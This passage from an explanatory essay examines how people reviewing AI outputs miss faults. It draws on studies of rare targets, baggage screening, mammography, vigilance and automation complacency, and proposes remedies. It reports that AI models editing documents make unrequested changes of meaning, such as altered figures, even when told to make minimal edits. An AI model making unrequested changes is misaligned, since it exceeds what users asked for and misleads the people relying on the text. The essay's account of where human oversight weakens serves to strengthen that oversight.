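These studies measured what models change, but nobody appears to have measured how many unrequested changes of meaning people notice. The closest study is *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), in which three loan reviewers raised no well-founded concern about most of the altered files they received. However, those files were deliberate forgeries, and the reviewers had no originals to compare them with.

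In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people who had revised AI-written text could feel that it captured their personal style even though it still had marks of AI prose. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with help from an AI model. Those who relied heavily on the model felt that the essay was less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as people who had written without it. People can evidently have a vague sense that a text has drifted from their voice and still be satisfied with it, and that sense wouldn't tell a reviewer which sentence to check.

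A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could insert known changes of meaning into some edited documents but not others, then give reviewers the edited version alone, both versions side by side, or a version with the differences marked. Until someone does this, the case for any remedy rests on the experiments with pictures and on the errors models are known to make.

### Marked differences

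Tracked changes and similar tools line up the words that two versions share and mark the rest as deleted or inserted. In the lease, a crossed-out "90" next to a new "30" would restore the visible sign of change that the edit removed. Like the cues that helped Rensink's viewers so much, the mark would direct the lawyer's attention to the change, and she wouldn't have to remember the old figure because both would be in front of her.

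Marking changes helps a reviewer when the marks are few. If a model corrects five sentences out of 50 and one correction alters a figure, a lawyer has five places to check. If it rewords all 50, every sentence is marked, so the marks no longer help her find the altered figure. She has to check whether each new sentence means the same as the old one, just as she would without marks. If the model has also merged or moved sentences, the comparison program may fail to match the old sentences to the new ones and show the old paragraph crossed out above the new one. She then has to work out which sentence replaced which before she can compare them.

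AI models rewrite heavily when they edit documents. Abdulhai and colleagues compared word frequencies before and after revision, using a measure that is zero when the frequencies are identical. Students revising their own essays mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted meaning least of the three models, averaged 0.48 when asked for a general revision. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns.

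Marks can also lead a reviewer to check the wrong thing. In the essay on self-driving cars, a reviewer going from mark to mark would see "drawbacks" and "benefits" replace slangier words and might approve each as an improvement in tone. But the two words are in the wrong order, and she would have to read the whole sentence for its meaning to notice.

### Limits on what an edit may touch

Marks help only when there are few of them, so it makes sense to limit the edit first. Asking the model to limit its changes is not enough, as the grammar corrections show. The software around the model can set a stronger limit. The user can send only the paragraph that needs work and have a program insert the result into the document, leaving the other pages exactly as they were. The program can also lock clauses, tables and quotations, or send back any edit that changes more than a set number of words.

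Giving a model short passages to edit may reduce the errors it makes. In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 60 on documents ten times as long. These were whole documents, so the scores don't prove that splitting a long one would work as well. A model that sees only one paragraph may also use a term differently from the rest of the document.

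Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which could in principle be used to make precise changes. The models scored about 3 to 9 points lower with the tools than without them. This suggests that tools alone may not make edits precise, but it isn't evidence against enforced limits on edits, because the models could still write out whole files and did so more often than they ran code. The setup was also basic, and many of the tasks required reorganising the whole document, which such limits would not allow.

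### Automatic comparison and the original text

Even when someone has asked for a large rewrite, a program can check some of the details. It can list every number, date and name in both versions and report whatever has appeared or disappeared. That would catch the 30 days in the lease, however much the surrounding text had changed. It would not catch a missing "perhaps" or two swapped doses, because both doses would still be on the list. To catch swapped values, the program has to match each number to the item it belongs to, as the scoring programs in DELEGATE-52 do. Writing such a program is worthwhile for a hospital that produces the same form every day, but probably not for a single report.

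If a second AI model says that two versions of a document have the same meaning, that is weak evidence that the figures match. Laban and colleagues tried general measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, and these accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the scores from their specialised programs. A newer model might do better, and a question about one sentence is easier than a question about a whole document.

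So a person has to compare the meaning of the edited version with the original. Beck and colleagues found that people who were looking for changes did far better than those who weren't, but even they missed half the changes among ten objects. This suggests telling the reviewer that her task is to find changes and giving her a short passage at a time. She could read each original sentence first, decide what it commits the writer to, and then look for that commitment in the new version. Starting from the original should also help her notice omissions. This is slow, and for a long document it may use up the time the AI saved. It makes most sense for passages where a changed meaning would do serious harm, such as the notice period in a lease.

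After several rounds of editing, the reviewer also has to choose which earlier version to compare with the latest draft. Comparing each draft with the one before leaves fewer marked changes to check, but if she misses an unrequested change from 90 days to 30 in the second draft, comparing the second draft with the third will not reveal it. Comparing the final draft with the first would, but the error would appear among all the changes she requested. She could do both with little extra work by checking the wording draft by draft and having a program compare the figures and names in the last draft with those in the first.

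## Airport screeners and rare targets

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and almost never see a bomb. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment on how this rarity affects searching. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures that roughly resembled the contents of a bag. They could take as long as they liked over each picture, and after each answer they learned whether they were right. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

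The volunteers also gave their "nothing here" answers faster when targets were rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner proposed that each correct "nothing here" encouraged people to stop a little sooner, until they gave up in less time than it usually takes to find a target.

### Stopping early or looking and dismissing

A screener can miss a gun because her quitting threshold has fallen and she stops searching before her eyes reach it. She can also look at the gun but decide it is probably a hair dryer because her criterion for identifying a weapon has become stricter. Peltier and Becker (2016) explain how to distinguish these causes. Stopping early should produce more misses in which the person never looked at the target, while a stricter criterion should produce more in which the person looked at it but didn't recognise it.

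Eye tracking supports the idea that people stop searching early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested whether people speed up simply because they keep giving the same answer. They put a target in 98% of their simulated bags. If repetition were the cause, people should have rushed their "yes" answers, but they didn't. They took much longer over the rare "no" answers and raised more false alarms. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. People's criterion and the time they took to say "no" followed the wave, while their sensitivity and time to say "yes" stayed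 the same. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence affects both the criterion and the quitting threshold.

A review protocol may therefore need to address both causes. Software that makes a reviewer open every page of an AI-written report before approving it could prevent some early stopping, but it would not help a reviewer who reads a wrong figure and decides it is probably right.

### Misses that people can correct

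Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people often see the rare target but press the wrong key out of haste. They had 20 young adults each search 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table shows the share of targets missed.

| Displays with a target | No correction key | With the key, before corrections | With the key, after corrections |
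|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Nobody told the participants when they had made a mistake, yet 94% of their corrections fixed a miss. Participants without the correction key also slowed down just after missing a rare target, as people tend to do when they notice an error. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mainly causes errors of action rather than perception.

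The experiment was small, however. Each person saw only 20 targets in the rarest condition, so the difference between 31% and 10% is about four targets per person. In the group with the key, the final miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. That rise was not statistically significant, but with only ten people in the group, it could easily have been real.

Wolfe's group replied with its own experiments, and in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct their answers. The group had also tried penalising fast answers, which slowed people down, but they still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff countered that the penalties may have distracted people or led them to wait before starting to search. The experiment with targets in 98% of bags is harder for them to explain, because a habit of pressing one key should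 have made the "yes" answers faster.

Haste probably matters most in quick decisions about simple displays. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds on average, and screeners take three to five seconds per bag. But radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty responses explain radiologists' misses.

Someone who approves short AI-drafted messages with a single key press works almost as fast as a screener. The software could hold each approved message for a minute so she can call it back. This would have little downside, but it probably wouldn't help someone who spends 20 minutes on a report, since she has plenty of time to notice a slip before approving it.

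### Feedback and the expected fault rate

The effect also depends on what people learn about how rare the targets are. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 80% of the displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who received feedback after every answer missed more of the targets when they were rare and gave up sooner. For the 98 people who received no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses or search times, but they raised more false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback may suspect they are missing targets and so become more willing to report one.

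Caruso and colleagues found a similar pattern across published experiments. Feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift towards a strict criterion. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to analyse.

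Reviewers of AI outputs seldom hear whether each decision was right, but the effect can be strong without such feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their participants without the correction key missed three times the share of targets when targets were rare. These participants may not have needed feedback to learn that targets were rare, since a message on the screen announced the prevalence before each set of displays. Fleck and Mitroff's targets were also much rarer than Cox's, so comparing the studies can't show whether the message explains the result. Still, telling reviewers that a model is right 99% of the time may well have the same effect as feedback.

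### Mammograms in the normal workload

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer find it in about 0.3% of mammograms. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested them at work in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal workload under invented names. This raised the prevalence only to about 1%. Each added mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were tests. None reported recognising an inserted case.

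The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in the laboratory in about three hours and missed 12%. All six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Earlier evidence was mixed. A 2003 laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues found that prevalence did not significantly affect how well radiologists could tell diseased cases from healthy ones. But when Gur's group reanalysed the data, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed in a way consistent with a shift in criterion.

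Evans and colleagues could not make prevalence the only difference between their two settings. Radiologists would have noticed if half of their real patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would have required thousands of normal cases. The researchers argue that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder when they believe a patient's health depends on them. That seems reasonable, but other differences remain. The readers marked 20% of healthy cases as abnormal in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. From these rates, c falls from 0.16 in the clinic to −0.28 in the laboratory, and d' rises from 1.37 to 1.79. This rough calculation from pooled data suggests that the readers may also have been better at telling the cases apart in the laboratory, perhaps because they searched longer or had fewer interruptions.

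### Fewer faults as an AI system improves

If reviewers of AI outputs respond to rarity as these searchers did, they will miss a larger share of faults as the AI system improves, though the total number of misses can still fall. Suppose a company's reviewers check 1,000 AI-drafted letters a week. Half of the letters from the first model are faulty, but only 1% of those from its successor are. The table applies the volunteers' miss rates from the 2005 experiment to these reviewers.

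| Per 1,000 letters | First model | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty letters | 500 | 10 |
| Share missed | 7% | 30% |
| Faults missed | 35 | 3 |
| Faults caught | 465 | 7 |
| Letters read per fault caught | about 2 | about 143 |

Customers receive 3 faulty letters instead of 35, because faults fell by a factor of 50 while the miss rate grew by a factor of about 4. This gain could disappear if the company sent 12 times as many letters, which it might be tempted to do with a better model. It could also disappear if the company dropped other safeguards, or if the remaining faults did much more harm than the old ones.

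The rise in the miss rate matters most when a company estimates how much protection its reviewers provide. Suppose the company tests them on a sample in which half of the letters are faulty, and they miss 7% of the faulty ones. It would expect them to miss 0.7 faults per 1,000 letters from the new model, but they would miss 3. A test with a realistic share of faults would avoid this error, but reviewers would have to read about 100 letters for each fault.

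### Faults that almost never appear

One kind of fault can be extremely rare even when faults as a whole are fairly common. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) examined this with data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search bags for forbidden items. The game provided millions of searches, far more than a laboratory could collect. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

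Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection, with detection dropping by about the same number of percentage points each time an item became ten times rarer. The curve explained 92% of the variation in detection. Players may have been less familiar with the rarest items, so some misses could come from a lack of knowledge rather than limited attention.

Some targets in mammography are also much rarer than others. About 0.5% of screened patients have cancer, but architectural distortion, one sign of it, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases. Similarly, an AI system that drafts medical letters might get the format wrong in 5% of them and name the wrong allergy in one out of 5,000. A reviewer who catches nearly every formatting error will have an excellent overall catch rate, but that rate is almost no evidence of whether she would notice a wrong allergy.

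Rewards may help reviewers find rare faults. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looked for several targets at once, and the rarer a target was, the less often they found it. Higher rewards reduced this effect. A company could give reviewers extra credit for finding a serious, unusual fault, but it would first have to decide which faults deserve it.

### Short bursts of frequent targets

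Wolfe's group had more success with bursts of frequent targets than with penalties for fast answers. Between long periods with rare targets and no feedback, people did a short block with many targets and feedback on every answer. As Caruso and colleagues describe, this made people more willing to report a target, even after targets became rare again. People seem to have judged how common targets were from the bursts because they received feedback only then.

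The group later tested newly trained airport screeners, as Hopkin describes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners checked five sets of bags, with many forbidden items in the fourth set and few in the others. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Some of the improvement on the fifth set may have come from practice, since the screeners had already checked four others.

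A looser criterion brings more false alarms. As a rough illustration, suppose reviewers of 1,000 AI outputs, ten of them faulty, perform like the radiologists in Evans's study. They would miss 3 faults and flag 198 sound outputs at the clinic rates, and miss 1.2 faults and flag 267 sound outputs at the laboratory rates. At the laboratory rates, they would raise about 38 extra false alarms for each extra fault they caught. A hospital might gladly accept that many false alarms to stop a wrong dose, but hardly anyone would accept them to stop a typing error.

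Misleading feedback can also loosen the criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe a simulated mammography task in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report cancer, reversing the usual effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also reports a benefit. But an employer who tried this would be deceiving its reviewers about their work, and they might ignore all feedback once they found out. Bursts of practice items with honest feedback seem better.

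It may also be possible to choose people who are good at finding rare targets. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found more rare targets if they did well when targets were common, had a larger visual working memory, did better on a vigilance task and shifted their attention faster. Together with introversion, these measures accounted for more than half of the differences between people in finding rare targets. These results apply only to targets people know they are looking for.

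### Fake threats in real bags

Many airports add targets during normal work instead of in separate bursts. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat and then learns whether it was a projection. This makes targets more common and gives her feedback that real threats are too rare to provide. It also lets her employer measure her performance. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

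These projections are seeded errors, known faults placed among real items to test or train reviewers. They work as intended only if reviewers can't tell them from real errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of them unrealistic. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object or sat at an odd angle. Others showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 8% of the images unrealistic when the system put the threat inside a bag and 65% when it put the threat among loose items in a tray.

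Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projections. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this figure probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. Such images could also teach screeners to look for signs of projection instead of weapons. The measure is still useful for comparing screeners, since those who catch more projections also do better on a certification test.

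Radiologists did not recognise that Evans's cases had been inserted, probably because the cases were complete mammograms from real patients. An organisation that seeds errors into AI outputs could use real faults from earlier outputs. An invented fault, such as a clumsy sentence in otherwise fluent prose, might stand out, although a changed number would be harder to recognise.

The number of seeded errors matters too. Evans and colleagues needed the radiologists' habits to stay the same for their measurement, so they added errors at a rate they thought was too slow to change them. An organisation that wants to change reviewers' habits would have to add many more. In a queue of 1,000 outputs with ten faults, raising prevalence to 10% means planting faults in 90 sound outputs. The software then has to restore all 90 before they are used, including any that the reviewer approved. Adding 100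 faulty outputs that nobody will use is safer but gives reviewers more to read.

It is unclear how much seeding helps reviewers find real faults. Threats in real baggage are so rare that airports can hardly measure whether projection helps screeners find them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people check each image. Test cases may still be useful, since double screening is expensive and hard to beat. But an organisation that can afford a second reviewer shouldn't assume that seeded errors would do better.

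Any benefit may also be limited to the kinds of fault the organisation seeds. Players of Airport Scanner were sensitive to how often each item appeared, so planting invented citations in AI reports probably won't help reviewers find wrong doses, and might even make them worse at it. In the mixed searches described earlier, people missed far more of the category targets when the specific targets were much more common. Varying the seeded errors should reduce this problem, and an organisation can add each new kind of real fault it discovers, but it can't seed kinds that nobody has found yet.

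### Picking the most suspicious item

Another remedy changes the question people answer instead of the number of targets. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* tested "similarity search," in which people picked the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. In three experiments with about 40 adults each, people showed a strong low-prevalence effect with ordinary instructions. With similarity search, the researchers detected no effect, though they could have missed a small one in groups of this size.

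The method probably works because a person who has to pick something can't keep pressing "nothing here" and has to compare the items before choosing. It also requires no training or planted targets.

A reviewer of AI outputs could do something similar by marking the sentence most likely to be wrong in every output before deciding whether to approve it. In a letter about a patient's medicines, she might mark the dose and check it against the chart. If the letter contained two errors, she might find only one. She would also have to decide whether the marked sentence is wrong, and after 99 sound ones in a row she may assume the next is sound too. Requiring her to check the marked sentence against a source each time would make that decision depend less on her expectations.

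The instruction also has to specify what to look for. People in the experiments knew their target, and "most likely to be wrong" is much vaguer than "most like a T". Asking for the riskiest dose in a medical letter, or the least certain figure in a financial report, comes closer to what the experiments tested. With such a specific instruction, as with a checklist, a reviewer may miss other kinds of fault.

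## Long watches over reliable machines

Rare targets cause misses even in short sessions, as the baggage experiments showed, and a long watch adds another problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written for a study of tank crews, recounts how British aircrews in the Second World War spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. The crews were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find how long a radar watch should last.

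### Mackworth's clock

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step per second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. About one movement in 100 was a skip, and anyone who looked away for a moment could not go back and check.

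People watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, but the people who took the break recovered completely. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the loss at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments, the fall was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

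Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. One group waited for a telephone call, and after an hour a caller urged them to try harder. Their detection rose sharply. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. They knew to expect more signals then, but this made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the telephone call as a helpful interruption and conclude that urging people to be attentive did nothing. Because the call both interrupted people and urged them to try harder, the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Still, a memo telling reviewers to stay alert seems closer to the second group's briefing, which didn't help.

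### Worse discrimination or more caution

A falling hit rate could reflect lower sensitivity (d') or a stricter criterion (c). Early experiments gave conflicting results about which happens. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed that the answer depends on how fast events arrive and whether the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard.

In Parasuraman's first experiment, as Klein and Feltmate describe it, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for three 15-minute blocks. In the "successive" task, every sound was the same tone and the target was slightly louder, so listeners had to remember the normal loudness. In the "simultaneous" task, every sound was a burst of noise and the target had a tone inside it, so each burst contained everything listeners needed to judge it. Targets made up the same share of sounds at both speeds. Listeners rated their confidence on a four-point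 scale after every sound, which let Parasuraman estimate their sensitivity separately from their caution.

Hits and false alarms both fell in all four conditions, the usual sign of a stricter criterion. Sensitivity fell only when the task was successive and the sounds came fast. In a second experiment, with flashing lights, sensitivity also fell only in the successive task.

Someone who watches an AI system's readings scroll past and has to remember what is normal faces the harder combination of a fast feed and a reliance on memory. Printing the permitted range beside each reading would make the task simultaneous, and slowing the feed would also help. Neither change would stop the watcher from becoming more cautious about reporting problems.

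A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, including many outside Parasuraman's combination. But in 2016, Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this loss could be an artefact of false alarms too rare to measure.

A watcher's measured sensitivity, d', can appear to fall when she has only become more cautious. Suppose her true d' stays at 3 while her criterion for reporting a signal rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Her hit rate falls from 84% to 50%, and her false-alarm rate falls from 2.3% to 0.13%. If each block contains only 50 non-signals, researchers will probably count one false alarm in the first block and none in the last. They can't compute d' from a rate of zero, so they commonly substitute half a false alarm, which gives a rate of 1%. Her d' then appears to drop from about 3 to 2.3.

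Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. Some people also saw occasional lures, such as words for other animals, which produced enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers pooled all the non-targets, but not when they compared targets with lures alone. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think rejecting every loss of sensitivity goes too far, because Thomson's criticism concerned short, easy modern tasks and left out much of the older literature.

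### Tired, bored or expecting nothing

Researchers also disagree about the cause. One explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the watcher can restore it. The strongest evidence is that the decline is worse when events come faster, even if the share of signals stays the same. *Vigilance and Target Detection* adds that people do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which deprives them of short rests between events. In one experiment, several hundred practice trials made detection nearly automatic, and performance then held steady throughout the watch.

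A second explanation is that watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. This would explain why people in some experiments monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. The first explanation doesn't easily account for those results. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) summarises more direct evidence from recent work, in which unrelated thoughts became more frequent as performance fell, and raising people's motivation and interest reduced both changes. More interest should not have helped so much if the watchers had simply run out of a resource. But more complex tasks don't always help, since people who monitored three displays in another experiment declined sooner than usual.

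A third explanation is that watchers start out expecting more signals than there are and report fewer as they learn the true rate, even if they are neither tired nor bored. In 1978, Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that this adjustment could account for much of the rise in the criterion. On this view, a rest would fix the problem only if it changed what watchers expected. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that people who trained with frequent signals later did better than people who trained with rare ones, whatever the rate in the test. Screeners likewise benefited from bursts of frequent targets.

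Watchers may also have lapses, periods when they don't take in the display at all. During a lapse, a person neither reports signals nor raises false alarms, which can look like a mixture of greater caution and lower sensitivity. Researchers separate these possibilities by varying the signal's strength and plotting how often people report it. Greater caution shifts the whole curve towards stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because people miss even obvious signals.

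*Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) used this method with 99 young adults and found evidence for all three. A later paper from McCarley's group, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, reported changes in caution, lapses and guessing but not in sensitivity. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different task. Changes in caution and lapses now seem to be the usual pattern, with a real loss of sensitivity in some demanding tasks. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single cause accounts for all the findings.

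During a lapse, a reviewer isn't taking in the screen, so making a fault more conspicuous won't help her notice it. Lapses may do less harm when the work involves thinking. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* found that lapses increased during a cognitive monitoring task, but that this had a modest effect on people's answers, partly because other changes offset it.

### Long sessions at work

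Most of this evidence comes from volunteers who knew that researchers were testing them. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found 608 indexed studies of the vigilance decrement, but only four from real work. A brief wartime report found that radar operators' detection fell after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later study of 16 radar operators found no decline. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour caught no fewer projected threats than screeners who worked for 20 minutes.

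In the fourth study, of 148 radiologists in Norway, cancer detection fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 mammograms in a sitting. The researchers could not rule out that radiologists had put difficult cases aside for later.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed mammograms from more than a million women in England, read by 360 experts. They found no significant change in the rate of cancer detection as experts read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The experts appear to have become more cautious about calling women back, and to have stopped searching sooner, without becoming worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The same pattern appeared in the half of the trial where the second expert read the cases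 in reverse order, so easier cases late in the session can't explain it.

This is strong evidence against a large decline, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five extra cases (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 cases, that is roughly 8% lower odds, with a range from 21% lower to 3% higher. Over the first 100 cases it is about 4% lower, close to the Norwegian figure. The two studies' results may therefore differ less than their conclusions suggest.

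In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) consider watching an automated system for rare failures to be perhaps the worst possible job for human attention. They cite a review of research on military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding tasks in which performance fell within 5 to 15 minutes. They expect people to disengage further as AI systems improve.

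The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A radar blip or a swimmer in trouble may be visible only briefly, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert has finished. The experts also chose their own pace and breaks. The 22 baggage screeners in the airport study controlled the timing too, and they showed a clear decline only when the workload was high. Reviewing an AI-written report is more like reading mammograms, if no quota forces the reviewer to rush. Watching an AI system handle live telephone calls is more like watching radar, so the laboratory warnings apply to it more directly.

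### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A radar operator looks for the signal herself, but someone who supervises an automated system looks for times when the machine has missed something or gone wrong. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this kind of supervision in a 1993 flight simulation. Forty people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to step in when the automation failed to deal with one. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others.

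After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. They were evidently able to monitor the machine, but gave it less attention when its reliability was constant and they had other work to do.

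Reviewers of AI outputs are often in this position, checking drafts between other duties. Giving them time set aside only for checking would remove the condition under which complacency appeared. Making the AI system unreliable from time to time would be a poor remedy, because the extra faults could do harm. Seeded errors, such as the projected threats at airports, are a safer way to vary what reviewers experience.

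Even a variable system in these experiments failed many times. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested how well people notice a failure that happens only once. Participants had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one together with other tasks. In the simple and combined conditions, more people noticed the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than in the last 10. People who had only the complex task did equally well in both periods.

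The simple watch may have been too dull and the combined one too busy, with the complex task on its own holding attention best. That would fit both the boredom and the overload explanations, though each person faced only one failure, so the experiment reveals little about any individual. It also shows that "give reviewers a single task" is incomplete advice, because reviewers may still drift if that task is to stare at a status light.

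A better machine can also reduce the effort people put into judgment. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, with AI assistance of differing quality. Recruiters with high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI, according to a summary by Ethan Mollick quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). These recruiters were not on a long watch, and they may have judged that checking was not worth the trouble.

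### The price of a catch

That judgment can be rational. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, analysed how much people must be paid to check AI outputs. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains that a reviewer has to spend effort on outputs that are almost always right, so the pay needed to keep her checking rises sharply as the AI improves.

A simple case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer cares only about pay and receives a bonus for each fault she catches. Let c be the cost to her of one check, in time and effort (here c is not the criterion), p the prevalence of faults and h her catch rate when she checks. If she approves without checking, she catches nothing. A check earns her the bonus B with probability p × h, so it is worth her while only if B × p × h is at least c. The smallest sufficient bonus is

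B = c/(p × h)

If each check costs a reviewer $1 and she catches 80% of faults, the bonus for each fault caught must be $25 to cover her costs when 5% of items are faulty, and $250 when 0.5% are. If rarity also lowered her catch rate to 60%, as the search experiments suggest it might, the $250 bonus would have to rise to $333.

The total bill depends on whether the employer pays a bonus for each catch or for each output that is correct after review. The table compares the two for 1,000 outputs and a catch rate of 80%. Both bonuses have to be the same size, because a check raises the chance of a correct output by p × h, the same amount by which it raises the chance of a catch.

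| Prevalence | Faults caught | Bonus needed | Total, paying per catch | Total, paying per correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | $25 | $1,000 | $24,750 |
| 0.5% | 4 | $250 | $1,000 | $249,750 |

Paying reviewers per correct output becomes very expensive when the AI is reliable, because nearly all the outputs would have been correct anyway. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

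Paying per catch keeps the total at $1,000, but it has other problems. A reviewer who checks 100 outputs a day at 0.5% prevalence would catch nothing on about two days in three, and few people would accept such an irregular income. She would also have a strong reason to call doubtful passages faults, so someone would have to check her catches. And because the employer pays $250 for each fault caught, it would be cheaper not to review at all if a fault does less than $250 of harm. The Wharton article lists skipping review as one rational response, along with delaying the AI system or choosing a less reliable one.

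The article's more useful suggestion is to have AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look. If 0.5% of outputs have faults and 80% of those faults occur in one recognisable tenth of the outputs, prevalence in that tenth is 4%, and the bonus needed there falls to about $31. The employer would have to accept the faults in the other nine-tenths or catch them in some other way.

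Planting errors would also reduce the bonus needed. If 5% of outputs contained a realistic planted error, in addition to the 0.5% with real ones, a bonus of about $23 for each error caught, planted or real, would be enough.

The model leaves out professional pride and concern for other people, which also motivate people. The experts who read mammograms did not need a bonus for each cancer they found. But according to the article, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when an AI system rarely fails. A clerk who approves routine letters probably also has less of that motivation than a radiologist.

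### Breaks, feedback and accountability

Breaks have the best record in laboratory studies. A half-hour break fully restored detection in Mackworth's experiment, and much shorter breaks can help. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in performance on a two-part monitoring task. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that most laboratory studies of breaks found a benefit.

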